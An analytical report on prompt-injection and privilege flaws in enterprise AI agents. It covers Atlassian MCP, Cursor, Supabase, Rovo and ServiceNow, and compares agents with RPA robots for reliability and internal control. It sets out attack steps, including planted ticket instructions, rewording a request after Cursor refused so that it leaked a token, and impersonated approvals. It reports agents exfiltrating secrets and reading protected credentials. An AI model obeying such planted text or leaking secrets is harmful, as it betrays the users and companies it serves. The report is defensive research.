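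If a customer's ticket leads the agent to open a confidential page, every check correctly passes because the engineer is allowed to open that page. ServiceNow's impersonation flaw was different because the system misidentified who was making the request. Atlassian's audit log records the tool, action and employee for each request, so an investigator would find the engineer's name beside something the engineer never chose to do. If the company connects the agent with a stored token instead of individual logins, the log may show only a shared service account.

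### A ticket that collects internal data

In June 2025 researchers at the network security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack of this kind on Jira Service Management. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describe four steps:

1. An outsider files a support ticket that contains instructions for an agent.
2. A support engineer asks an agent to handle the ticket. In the demonstration the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and used Atlassian's MCP server.
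3. The agent follows the instructions and collects internal data that the engineer can see but the outsider can't.
4. The agent writes the data into the ticket, where the outsider reads it.

The outsider never connects to the MCP server. Unlike EchoLeak, the attack doesn't need an image or an approved website to get the data out, because the company designed the ticket to carry replies to outsiders. A security tool that watches for connections to unfamiliar websites would not detect it.

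Waizel and colleagues used a simple Google search to find many companies' support portals, so an attacker could easily find somewhere to file a ticket. The search doesn't show how many of those companies have an agent reading the queue. Cato published a video of the attack but no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the attack can work.

The researchers also describe a longer attack, which they did not carry out. An intruder takes over a business partner's email account and files a feature request. When a product manager uses an agent to answer it, the agent adds a comment to every open Jira issue with a link to a fake internal document. An employee who clicks the link gets malware. The attack works without the agent itself leaking anything, because employees expect links in their own Jira issues to come from colleagues, and the agent posts these with the product manager's permissions.

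Cato recommends a rule that blocks agents' requests to create, add or edit anything, or at least raises an alert, and it sells a product that can apply such a rule. Blocking all these requests would also stop the agent from answering tickets. Willison (2025) suggests a narrower limit: a person should confirm any reply that an attacker could see before the agent posts it. He notes that Atlassian's server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta by itself, and he doubts that Atlassian could do much to fix this.

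Atlassian doesn't appear to have announced a specific fix. In an undated note to customers, it warns that models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions" and advises giving agents as little access as possible and having a person approve any change. It also calls using agents through MCP a "customer-elected action", which leaves customers largely responsible for managing the risk.

### An email that reaches a developer's computer

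The engineer in Cato's demonstration could see that the ticket came from a customer, but tickets often move on to people who have less reason to suspect that a customer wrote them. Support staff may work in Zendesk, a customer service program, while developers work in Jira. Many companies automatically copy tickets from Zendesk to Jira so that developers see the faults customers report.

*AgentFlayer*, published in August 2025 by Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, describes how an attacker could use this connection. The attacker emails a company's support address. Zendesk turns the email into a ticket, and the synchronisation copies the ticket into Jira. When a developer asks Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to deal with the ticket, Cursor reads the outsider's text on a computer that holds the developer's code and passwords.

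Zenity Labs tested only the last part of this route, starting from a ticket already in Jira. Its researcher first used a ticket to ask openly for API keys (passwords that programs use) from the project's code, and Cursor refused because handing them over would be unsafe. The researcher then reworded the request to be less obvious, and Cursor found a login token in the code and leaked it.

The second test targeted dummy credentials for Amazon's cloud service, stored outside the project's folder. A Cursor setting meant to protect such files was on, but it didn't stop Cursor from reading them. Cursor rejected several attempts, then found the credentials and prepared a web request that would have sent them to an outside site. The researcher had turned off auto-run, the mode in which Cursor acts without asking, so the credentials stayed on the computer.

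The refusals show that the model's training offered some protection. They would also slow a real attacker, who could not see a stranger's copy of Cursor explain why it refused. But an attacker can test the attack on their own copy first, much as Khan tested the Cline attack on a copy of Cline's repository. Zenity calls the attack "0click", although the developer still has to ask Cursor to handle the ticket.

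Synchronisation can also carry data out. If Cursor posts a secret as a comment on the Jira ticket, and the company copies comments in both directions, the secret reaches Zendesk, where the customer may be able to read it.

Zenity Labs reported the problem on 27 June. Three days later Cursor's makers replied that it was a "known issue" and that users should connect only to MCP servers that access trusted content. The connection to Zendesk brings outsiders' text into the company's own Jira, but a developer could easily conclude that Jira's content is trusted because only colleagues have accounts there. The administrator who set up the connection may have done so years before anyone on the team used an agent, and had no reason to warn them.

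### How synchronisation loses the author

A program that copies a ticket into Jira must create it under a Jira account, and the outsider who wrote the ticket usually doesn't have one. Synchronisation programs therefore commonly create everything under a single account of their own. *How to Impersonate a Comment in Jira On-premise*, from the manual for one such program, Exalate, explains that a copied comment appears under a "proxy user" by default.

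An administrator can set Exalate to keep a comment's original author, but according to Exalate's *How to Impersonate a Comment in Jira Cloud*, this works only if the author has an account in the receiving system. Otherwise, Exalate attributes the comment to the proxy user. The option therefore works for colleagues but loses the names of most outsiders, which a security check would need.

Other products behave similarly. Atlassian's *How to change the Reporter for a JSM* describes a synchronisation feature in Jira Service Management that lists the connection's account as the reporter of every new issue. On Atlassian's user forum, Kimball (2022) complained that tickets created from Zendesk all showed "ZenDesk Support for Jira" as the reporter and that nobody could change it. The reporter field omitted even the names of Kimball's colleagues, who had accounts in both systems.

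Before agents, this was mainly a nuisance. In one example from Atlassian, a company measured how quickly it answered customers, but Jira didn't count its automatic replies as answers because the account that posted them also ran the synchronisation.

Losing track of who wrote a ticket matters more once an agent reads it, because several defences rely on the assumption that *the name on a record is its author's*. On GitHub, Claude Code Action and the Codex action check by default whether the person who started them can edit the project. A similar check on a copied Jira ticket would look up the synchronisation program's account, which is internal and trusted, and let the ticket through. David C's rule of thumb is that an agent's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is reading. That rule also can't be applied automatically if the system no longer has a record of who that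 person is.

One of Exalate's suggested workarounds puts the author's name and email address at the top of the copied comment. This helps a human reader, but software shouldn't rely on it, because an outsider can type a similar line into the message. A separate field that only the synchronisation program can fill in would be more dependable. An Exalate employee who answered Kimball proposed a custom field to show which member of staff was handling a ticket, and a company could mark tickets from outside the same way. The agent might still obey the text in a marked ticket, but the software around the agent could withhold its tools while it reads that ticket.

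These examples come from a few products, and Exalate's instructions for self-hosted Jira apply only to its older version. Zenity doesn't report whose name would have appeared on a ticket that took its full route. A company can check its own connection by sending itself a support email from a private address and looking at the copy in Jira.

### Secret keys copied into a support thread

An agent can also read tickets directly from a company's database. In 2025 General Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, demonstrated an attack on a sample support system built with Supabase, a database service. According to Tansive, which makes a tool for defending against such attacks, the system had one table for tickets, one for the messages in them, and one for secret keys to other services. An outsider posted a message containing instructions for an agent. When a support worker used Cursor, an AI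 coding tool, to read the tickets, its agent copied the keys into a new message in the same thread, where the outsider could read them.

The database used row-level security, a set of rules that determines which rows of a table each account may see. Supabase's reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), denies that MCP bypasses these rules. That is accurate, but the rules did not keep the keys from the outsider. The outsider's account could not open the table of keys, so the leak went through the agent, which used a more privileged account that could open it and copied the keys into a row the outsider was allowed to read.

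Supabase had tried to make the agent ignore such instructions. It wrapped database query results in warnings that told the model not to follow commands in the results, and tested the warnings on weaker models that were easier to fool. It also experimented with using a model to detect dangerous content. The company reports that these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it, and concludes that "guardrails alone aren't enough".

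A read-only connection would have stopped the agent from posting in the thread. Supabase offers one but still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode, because the agent can still read secrets. It may then leak them another way, such as through a web address, as in several of the email attacks.

Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live data a business runs on. Developers can work on a test copy instead, although Supabase acknowledges that many people who build software with AI have only the live database. Support staff can't follow this advice, because the tickets they have to answer are live data. For them, a better remedy is an account that can read the ticket tables and nothing else. That would have prevented this leak even if the agent had obeyed the whole message. Supabase said it was working on access tokens with narrower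 permissions of this kind.

### Atlassian's own assistant

Atlassian's note emphasises that connecting an agent through MCP is optional. But Atlassian's built-in assistant, Rovo, is on by default for customers with Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. It searches Jira, Confluence and other connected programs with the permissions of the person using it. In August 2026 two security firms published different ways to make it leak what it finds.

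In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a document containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to the address of the attacker's website, and opens that address without asking. A user returning to the chat sees some suggested changes to tickets and no sign of the leak. PromptArmor says an attacker could also put the instructions in a support ticket, but it demonstrated the attack only with an uploaded file.

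The attack still worked after an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation, because Rovo could still open web addresses. The Hacker News (2026) found that Atlassian's description of the setting doesn't make clear whether it covers addresses that Rovo composes itself. An administrator could therefore have turned off web search and reasonably believed that Rovo could no longer reach outside websites.

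The other attack, Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), works like the firm's SearchLeak attack on Copilot. The attacker puts instructions in a link to the real Rovo page, and Rovo gave no warning that they had come from a link. An outsider could send such a link in a support ticket as easily as in an email. On Bugcrowd, a service for reporting security flaws, loacker's public report *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)* describes extracting a private API key from a Confluence page. Atlassian paid $6,000 for the report but took eight months to fix the flaw, from 4 November 2025 to 8 July 2026.

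Administrators can block Rovo for particular products. But according to The Hacker News, if a company uses several Jira products, Rovo's search and chat remain available until the administrator has blocked it in all of them.

### What the vendors changed

| Case | Who could write the instructions | Whose permissions the agent used | How data could leave | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
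| Atlassian's MCP server | Anyone able to file a ticket | Support engineer's | A reply in the ticket | General advice to customers |
| Cursor connected to Jira | Anyone able to email support, if tickets are copied to Jira | Developer's | A web request or a Jira comment | Called it a known issue and gave advice |
| Supabase | A customer with a support thread | A privileged database account's | A new message in the thread | Warnings around query results, with narrower tokens planned |
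| Rovo, uploaded file | The author of the file | Rovo user's | A web request | No confirmed fix by 8 August 2026 |
| Rovo, link | Anyone able to send the user a link | Rovo user's | A request for an image | Fixed on 8 July 2026 |

All five attacks were demonstrations. Supabase said in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, and neither Rovo report describes an attack on a real organisation. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacks have happened, because an attack would appear in the logs as an employee's account using data the employee was allowed to see. Varonis makes this point about Rovo, and it also applies to the other agents. Cato, Zenity, PromptArmor and Varonis all sell protection against attacks like these, but replies from the companies whose products were attacked support the basic finding. Cursor's makers already knew of the problem, Supabase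 agreed that the risk was real, and Atlassian paid for one of the reports.

The vendors' advice is harder to accept. When SecurityWeek asked for comment for *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, Atlassian said it was investing in further protection and told customers to verify that any content they give its products "comes from a trusted source". Cursor's makers had told Zenity much the same a year earlier. Staff can follow this advice with a file they find online, but not with a support queue, which exists to receive messages from people the company has no reason to trust.

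## How did a chatbot's login shortcut become a route to administrator rights?

The attacks on ticket queues depended on a stranger's text misleading an employee's agent. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, reported a different kind of failure in ServiceNow, an online platform that large organisations use to run help desks and other internal services. An outsider who knew an administrator's email address could pose as that administrator and have an agent create a new administrator account. The order appeared to come from someone entitled to give it, so the outsider didn't need deceptive text to mislead the model.

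AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher and called it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The firm sells a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents, so it has a commercial interest in making that claim, but ServiceNow accepted the report and fixed the flaw within a week.

### The chatbot before agents

Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot, works out what an employee wants and picks a matching topic, a prepared workflow for one job such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. The topic can follow only the paths its developer wrote. According to *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* (Willing, 2026), this is why people long regarded the chatbot as fairly low-risk.

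Employees can also use the chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. A static secret, in effect a password that never changes, shows that a message comes from an approved connection. A feature called auto-linking then matches the sender to a ServiceNow account, and the rest of the conversation runs under that account. This is a reasonable shortcut if Slack has already checked who the employee is and nobody else has the secret. A mistake also does little harm as long as *a chatbot can do only what its topics allow*.

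### What the agent release added

When ServiceNow released AI agents, it added new chatbot channels so that outside bots and agents could work with them. These channels reused the static secret and auto-linking, but ServiceNow gave every customer the same secret. Anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any customer where the channels were active. Auto-linking required only an email address, with no second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, so someone with the secret and a user's email address could send messages as that user.

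AppOmni considered the risk from these two faults alone "relatively minimal". An impersonator could at most send a message to a human in the IT department, such as a request for a new contractor's account. Replies went to a preset address that the impersonator didn't control, so the impersonator couldn't answer any questions.

The danger came from an internal topic that started agents. ServiceNow had built an interface that let outside agents give work to its own agents after logging in. But after the login, the interface only rewrote each request as a chatbot message and put it in Virtual Agent's queue, where the internal topic started the agent. Costello worked out that a message sent straight to the chatbot could name the same topic, with only the shared secret and an email address required.

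Administrators had little chance of noticing this, because ServiceNow blocked customers from opening the topic in its design tool. Costello found that the topic could start any active agent that the user had permission to run, but ServiceNow's instructions suggested tighter limits. Its *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer*, from May 2025, explains that an agent becomes available in the chatbot once an administrator turns on its display there and selects who may use it. An administrator who had left the display off could reasonably believe that the chatbot couldn't start the agent.

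### From an email address to an administrator account

Costello demonstrated the attack in five steps:

1. The attacker sends the chatbot a message with the shared secret and an administrator's email address. Auto-linking connects the conversation to the administrator's account.
2. The message names the internal topic and an agent called Record Management, which ServiceNow supplied as an example. This agent had a tool that could create a record in any table, including the tables of users and their roles. Its identifier was the same at every customer, so the attacker didn't need to look it up.
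3. The message asks the agent to create a user and then make that user an administrator. The second job requires the new user's identifier, which the attacker can't see. The agent can, because it has just created the user.
4. The agent asks for confirmation before each change. The attacker never receives the question, but waits a few seconds and sends an approval in the administrator's name.
5. The attacker sets a password for the new account through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logs in.

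Requiring everyone to log in through the company's central system might not have stopped the attack. AppOmni points out that the attacker could have told the agent to allow direct logins, or to open an unprotected interface to the company's data and reach it without using an account.

### The fix and the evidence of use

Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. On 30 October ServiceNow replaced the secret, removed the Record Management agent and updated most of the systems it hosts. Customers who run the software themselves needed version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 of the Now Assist AI Agents application, and version 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API.

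ServiceNow kept its first advisory on the flaw behind a customer login, according to The Stack, and told Costello that it had delayed public disclosure to give customers running their own copies time to update. The official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* lists a score of 9.8 on an older version of the same scale.

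ServiceNow said in January that it was "unaware of this issue being exploited in the wild", and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. But an attack might have been hard to spot. Costello told TechInformed that investigators can't tell from the chatbot's conversation logs whether someone faked the user's identity. They would have to notice an unfamiliar network address in another log, or a new administrator with an outside email address.

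He also told TechInformed that all customers were at risk because they received the example agent by default. That seems too broad, since he wrote in his own post that the example agents came with the Now Assist AI application. Nearly half of AppOmni's customers in the Fortune 100 used that product family and Virtual Agent.

### Agents that recruit other agents

In November 2025, two months before BodySnatcher became public, AppOmni described another weakness in ServiceNow's agents. Unlike BodySnatcher, it involved deceptive text, and all the accounts used were genuine.

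If a ServiceNow agent can't finish a task, a program called the Orchestrator looks for another agent that can. Three conditions make this possible, and all were met by default. The language model must support the feature, and both available models did. The agents must belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically put agents in one team if an administrator deployed them to the same assistant. Each agent must also be "discoverable", and ServiceNow made agents discoverable when someone published them.

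Costello set up an assistant for administrators with two agents that ServiceNow supplied. One sorted incident tickets and could only read and summarise them. The other was Record Management. He then created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's, and filed a ticket as that user. In the ticket's description, he instructed any agent reading it to copy in the text of another, confidential ticket, and to find a more capable agent if it couldn't.

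When the administrator asked for the ticket to be sorted, the sorting agent called on Record Management, which copied the confidential text into the planted ticket, where the low-privileged user could read it. AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection, because the planted text works through an agent that the attacker can't use directly. The attack worked with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a malicious user an administrator and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

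The recruited agent had an administrator's access because ServiceNow's agents normally run with the privileges of whoever started the task, another example of the confused deputy problem. This ticket still carried its author's name, unlike many copied from Zendesk to Jira, so ServiceNow could have applied David C's rule of thumb and limited the agents to what its low-privileged author was allowed to read.

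Discovery also makes an individual agent harder to review. A reviewer might approve the sorting agent because it can only read tickets, without realising that it can also use the tools of every other agent on its team. *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a 2026 paper on multi-agent systems, notes that messages between agents can carry injected instructions past defences that check only outside input. The problem extends beyond ServiceNow's design. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) presents an attack in which one planted text gets several agents under a coordinating program to leak data together.

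### Why ServiceNow calls this intended

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also reports that the company confirmed that the behaviour was a deliberate design choice.

ServiceNow's *Understand AI agents* explains the reasons for the design. Agents use the Orchestrator when they have difficulty, and it passes work between them so that they can complete jobs with many steps. Customers therefore don't have to plan every handover in advance. This is convenient, but it also means that nobody may have considered what two particular agents could do together.

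ServiceNow offers several settings that reduce the risk:

- **Supervised mode** makes a tool wait for a person's approval. In a post on ServiceNow's website, Victor Chen recommends it for agents that can take sensitive or critical actions.
- **Role masking** gives an agent only some of the roles held by the person who started it. An administrator could then use a sorting agent without lending it the power to create other administrators.
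- **Access lists** control who may find and start each agent. ServiceNow's 2026 developer kit requires one for every agent, according to ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide*.

An access list wouldn't have stopped Costello's planted ticket, because an administrator started the task and was allowed to use both agents. Role masking would have stopped the agents from granting administrator rights, but it might not have protected the confidential ticket, since an agent that sorts tickets needs to read them. Masking also has no effect on an agent that runs under its own account, as ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains.

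AppOmni mainly advises putting weak and powerful agents in separate teams and supervising any tool that can change records or send email. It found that the attack worked only when tools ran without approval. The Hacker News (2025) describes the attack as an abuse of default settings. The agents do find each other through default settings, but the rest of the attack may not rely on them. In the BodySnatcher tests, Record Management's tool for creating records did require approval. According to ServiceNow's documentation, a separate setting that lets supervised tools run without approval is off by default.

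### A login fault or an agent fault?

Snyk's *ServiceNow's Virtual Agent Vulnerability Shows Why AI Security Needs Traditional AppSec Foundations* (2026) describes BodySnatcher as a chain of familiar mistakes: a password built into the product, an identity check that accepted an email address, and an agent with excessive privileges. Snyk, which sells code scanners, argues that a scanner would have caught the password. Willing likewise notes that the attack needed no clever prompt injection.

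ServiceNow has had other serious flaws of familiar kinds. In June 2026, someone apparently exploited a bug in one of its interfaces to reach customer data (Fadilpašić, 2026, *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data*). That August, Techzine reported four vulnerabilities in ServiceNow, including an SQL injection.

The agent helps explain why the same impersonation went from a minor problem to a critical one, while the conventional reading explains only how an outsider got in. MITRE's entry classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a fault in what the software could do after the login.

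The agent also made the channel useful to an attacker who could send requests but not see the replies. With an ordinary form for creating records, the attacker would have had to see the new user's identifier before assigning a role. The agent accepted both tasks in one request and filled in the identifier itself. A script could do the same, but somebody would first have had to decide that the chatbot should be able to create administrators, whereas a general agent could do it without anyone making that decision.

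AppOmni concludes that agents "significantly amplify the impact of traditional security flaws". It is right about the impact, but its post traces the shared secret and the weak matching to the channels that ServiceNow added for agents, not to the old chatbot. ServiceNow did carry over the chatbot's way of connecting outside programs, which had been tolerable when those programs could reach only fixed topics.

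The planted ticket is harder to explain as a login fault. Comparing how the same repairs would have affected both attacks shows the difference.

| Repair | BodySnatcher | Planted ticket |
|---|---|---|
| A different secret for each customer | Stops anyone who lacks that customer's secret | No effect |
| A second proof of identity when linking accounts | Stops the impersonation | No effect |
| Removing the Record Management agent | Stops the demonstrated attack but not the impersonation | Stops the demonstrated attack, unless another agent on the team can edit tickets |
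| Approval before each change | No effect, because the impersonator approves it | Stops it if the administrator reads the request carefully |
| Separate teams for weak and powerful agents | No effect, because the attacker names the agent directly | Stops the sorting agent from recruiting the powerful one |

Removing the powerful agent is the only measure that helps in both cases, but it doesn't fix the underlying weakness in either. ServiceNow itself tells customers in *Agentic AI security and governance* that agents raise security considerations beyond standard platform hardening.

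Customers can also recreate the problem by building agents as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed. Costello told TechInformed that an attacker can do more as a company adds agents for sensitive work. A security team that rated a weak login as low-risk therefore needs to reconsider whenever someone adds an agent behind that login, even if the login itself hasn't changed.

ServiceNow's *Configure Now Assist AI agents*, updated in June 2026, recommends giving each tool a single purpose, because multipurpose tools are harder for agents to use correctly. The advice is about performance, but a customer who followed it would also be less likely to build another tool that can create a record in any table.

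## What is lost and gained when agents take over the work of software robots?

ServiceNow's old chatbot was fairly safe because it could follow only the paths its developers had written. The software robots used in RPA have the same limit. The Federal RPA Community of Practice's *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), a guide for US government agencies, rates robots as less risky than human users in one respect, because "they can only do what they are programmed to do". A company that replaces a robot with an agent gives up this limit, but gets software that takes less time to set up and may keep working when a screen changes.

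### How a robot finds a button

Robots built with UiPath, an RPA vendor, find screen elements by selector rather than by position, because windows move. A selector is a stored description of an element and the elements that contain it, such as a button named "Save draft" in a window named "New invoice". At each step, the robot looks for an element that matches the description, then clicks it or types into it.

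If an update renames a button that a software robot has to click, the robot finds no match and the step fails. UiPath's *Troubleshooting selectors* lists browser updates, interface changes and slow programs among the causes of such failures. According to Microsoft, a Power Automate flow typically stops when this happens.

When a changed screen stops a software robot, staff have to do the work by hand until someone repairs the robot. The stop also protects the company, because a person has to look at the change before work resumes. Suppose an update replaces "Save draft" with two buttons, "Submit" and "Submit and pay". The robot would stop, but an agent asked to save the invoice might try one of the new buttons, and "Submit and pay" would send money. Few people would list the robot's stopping as a financial control, so a company that switches to an agent may not notice that it has lost one.

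RPA vendors now offer AI features that prevent these stops. Microsoft's feature finds another element for the robot to use so the flow can continue. UiPath's Healing Agent can also repair a run in progress, but UiPath says that with self-healing off, it provides only debugging information and recommendations. The robot then still stops, but the repair is quicker. That setting seems better for any step that pays, deletes or sends something, because a wrong guess there may be hard to reverse.

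### A robot and an agent fetch the same medical reports

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a robot with an agent on real work. A breast specialist in Brazil had been downloading patients' reports by hand from a laboratory's website. The researchers built a robot and an agent to find every patient and download their mammography and breast ultrasound reports from 2024 and 2025. Both had to ignore other documents, including pre-operative letters with similar names. Both processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025.

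| | Robot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Wrong downloads | 5 | 11 |
| Missed reports | 0 | 5 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

Each system made 456 decisions about whether to download a document. The published error rates imply that the robot got five wrong and the agent 16. By the same rates, the agent made 12 of its errors in the first round and four in the second, even though the patients and the website were the same. The robot made two errors in one round and three in the other. Someone who had tested only in the second round would have found almost no difference between the two systems.

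Schulz and colleagues could not explain why the agent's results changed, but they found the cause of the robot's errors in its logs. The website showed each report in a frame, a page within the page, and the robot sometimes picked the largest frame instead of the right one, or read a frame that was still loading. After they corrected the code, these errors stopped. The robot had not halted on any of the five errors, so a fixed script can also fail silently.

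The paper concludes that the two systems completed the task equally reliably, because both downloaded every expected report for every patient registered with the laboratory. This contradicts its own count of five missed reports, which favours the robot.

The website's layout did not change during the test, which favored the robot. Current models are also much stronger than Flash-Lite, so an agent built today might make fewer errors. But ordinary code captured each report for this agent and checked the text for signs of the wrong kind of document. An agent that did those steps itself might have done worse.

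### Do agents cope better when the screen changes?

Schulz and colleagues cite an earlier comparison as evidence that agents adapt better to changing screens. *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) tested a UiPath robot against Anthropic's computer-use agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, on three practice tasks. The robot completed one of these, a web form that rearranges its fields after each round, in all ten runs. The agent had only one run at the form. It found the moved fields correctly until the run failed because the application kept freezing.

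The claim that agents adapt better therefore rests on part of one failed run, on a form the robot also handled. A robot can find a moved field if its selector uses something that hasn't changed, such as the field's label. Neither study tested the case where an agent should help most, an unexpected redesign that breaks the robot.

In the other two tasks, the robot succeeded every time. The agent succeeded in nine of ten runs when watching a share price and six of ten when copying data from invoices. Some of the invoice runs failed after the agent opened an office program it didn't need. Průcha and colleagues acknowledge that ten runs are too few to establish a difference in reliability.

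The agent's clearest advantage was its short setup time. Its prompt took about 15 minutes to write, while the invoice robot took about four hours to build, partly because the developer was learning the text-recognition software. Each run of the agent, covering four invoices, cost about $0.28. If a developer costs $60 an hour, the time saved is worth $225, enough for about 800 runs. This comparison leaves out the robot's running costs and the cost of the agent's mistakes, but it suggests that agents suit jobs too rare to justify programming a robot.

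### Controls that relied on the script

Organisations have built controls around their robots, and most of them assume that *someone can read in advance what the robot will do*.

The login is the simplest example. The federal guide recommends giving unattended robots their own accounts, but automation often borrows a person's. Schulz and colleagues' robot and agent both used the physician's login, with her permission. The robot could use it only for the steps in its code, but the agent received the login details in its prompt, so misleading text might get it to reveal them or use them for something else. Hostile text is unlikely on a laboratory's website, but an agent that processes suppliers' invoices regularly reads documents written by outsiders.

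Under the federal guide, the process owner (the person who did the task before) checks a robot's results in a test environment before it goes into use. An administrator who can't edit the code then releases it. In effect, they approve a list of actions. With an agent, they can approve the prompt, the tools and the choice of model, but the list of actions doesn't exist until the agent runs. A successful test is also weaker evidence for an agent, since Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that agents often fail at a task they have already completed. Approval is still useful for the parts that remain ordinary code, such as the tool that captured the medical reports.

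The guide also recommends that different people develop, test and operate each robot, so that nobody can write a payment step and run it without a colleague seeing it. An agent decides on a step and carries it out immediately, so it acts as both developer and operator. Anyone who can edit its prompt also becomes a developer, perhaps without the training or the checks. In Průcha and colleagues' invoice test, Claude rewrote the prompt that it then followed. This did no harm in an experiment, but a company that lets an agent do this should have someone review the new prompt as they would new code.

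Cases that a robot can't process usually go into an exception queue for a person to handle. Schulz and colleagues' robot recorded missing reports and failed downloads this way, then carried on with the other patients. An agent can use such a queue too, but a case reaches it only if the agent recognises that something is wrong. Schulz and colleagues had told their agent to work around technical error messages instead of starting again. That makes sense when a browser tab loses focus, but in a payment system the same instruction could lead an agent to work around a warning that a person ought to read. A company can also require a person to approve certain transactions, which works with an agent as long as the approver doesn't get so many requests that they stop reading them.

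A fixed robot's logs are useful partly because an auditor knows what they should contain. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024) is guidance for COSO, which publishes widely used standards for companies' internal controls. It advises companies to make sure an auditor can retrace and reproduce everything an unattended robot did. It also recommends software that compares each run with its schedule and expected pattern, and raises an alert if, for example, a run takes much longer than it should.

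An agent may take different steps each time even when it is working correctly, so unusual steps are weak evidence of a fault. Its log can still record what it did, but running it again may not reproduce the result. The company has to check outcomes instead, such as whether each payment matches an order.

### How well the old controls worked

Many organisations may never have operated these controls properly. *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (GSA Office of Inspector General, 2024) examined the General Services Administration, the US agency that set up the community behind the federal guide. The agency had 119 active robots at the end of 2022. Its policy required it to monitor automatically for robots that accessed more data than authorised, review robot logs weekly and review each robot yearly.

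The agency never developed the monitoring, completed the yearly reviews or carried out the weekly checks. The staff responsible for the checks never received access to the logs. Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic, and in February 2023 the agency removed all three requirements from its policy.

After retiring 24 robots, the agency also missed its own 14-day deadline for removing access for 55 of the 56 people assigned to run them. The auditors checked the security plans for 16 systems that robots used and found that seven didn't mention robots. The agency's finance and technology chiefs agreed with the auditors' recommendations but disputed part of the finding.

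A script restricts what a robot can do even if nobody reads the robot's logs. If an organisation that wasn't checking its robots replaces the script with an agent, it removes the one control that worked without any effort from staff and must rely on reviews that it has already failed to carry out.

Scripted robots have weaknesses too. The auditors warn that a robot could wrongly delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed. Capping how many records one run can change would help with both robots and agents.

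### How people build agents into low-code workflows

A company can give an agent only part of a job. *ProAgent* (Ye, Cong and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for combining agents with RPA, describes two smaller roles inside a fixed workflow. In one, the agent processes data, for example by writing a report from a spreadsheet. In the other, it chooses the next branch from a list written in advance. A wrong choice can still do harm, but the agent can't take a branch that isn't on the list.

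Ye and colleagues built their demonstration on n8n, an open-source platform for building workflows by connecting ready-made blocks. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 public n8n templates that use a language model. The main task was writing text in 31% of them, extracting information in 18%, planning or carrying out multi-step tasks in 17%, and classification in 10%.

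Most of the AI configurations the researchers mapped were simple. In 37% of them, a chat model had nothing attached to it. Another 20% added only a parser, which puts the model's answer into a fixed format, and 8% combined a model with both memory and tools. The model usually had ordinary workflow blocks before and after it.

Only 167 templates, or 2.8%, had a person approve an action. In 68%, the model's output could reach an outside service, such as email, a messaging program or a database, without human approval. This includes 27% of all templates where the researchers also found no checking or routing step in between. These figures are a poor guide to how much harm could result, because they count a Slack message to a colleague as an outside action just like an email to a customer.

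About 30% of the templates had error handling, but only 11% had any that the researchers could link to the model's output. Most of it was meant to keep the workflow running. Of the 5,383 places with error handling, 48% had settings for continuing or taking another route after an error, 34% tried the step again, and 29% passed on output even when the normal data was missing. Only 2% deliberately stopped the workflow. The people who built these templates were therefore doing by hand what the RPA vendors' repair features do automatically. None of these settings helps when a model returns the wrong content in the right format, because the software doesn't register an error.

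Public templates are often examples, and a company that uses one can add its own approval step. The study examined workflow files without running them, so it can't show how often a model's mistake reached a customer. The two comparisons of robots and agents were experiments. None of the three studies reports a case in which an agent replaced a robot in a real business and caused harm, so they can't establish how common such incidents are on n8n, UiPath or similar platforms.

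### Wrong invoices per 10,000

Tang and colleagues examined n8n templates, including one that processes invoices. Someone uploads an invoice to Slack, software converts the image to text, and a Claude model extracts details such as the supplier and the amount due. Ordinary code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the result with existing records. Unclear cases go to a person. These precautions are sensible, but none fully checks the extracted details against the original invoice. If the model reads $1,250 as $12,500 on a new invoice, the entry may pass every check.

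Suppose a company processes 10,000 invoices, and its software makes errors at the rates Schulz and colleagues measured for medical reports. The robot's rate of 1.10% gives 110 errors, and the agent's rate of 3.51% gives 351. The damage depends on how many of these someone catches before the company pays:

missed errors = invoices × error rate × (1 − share caught)

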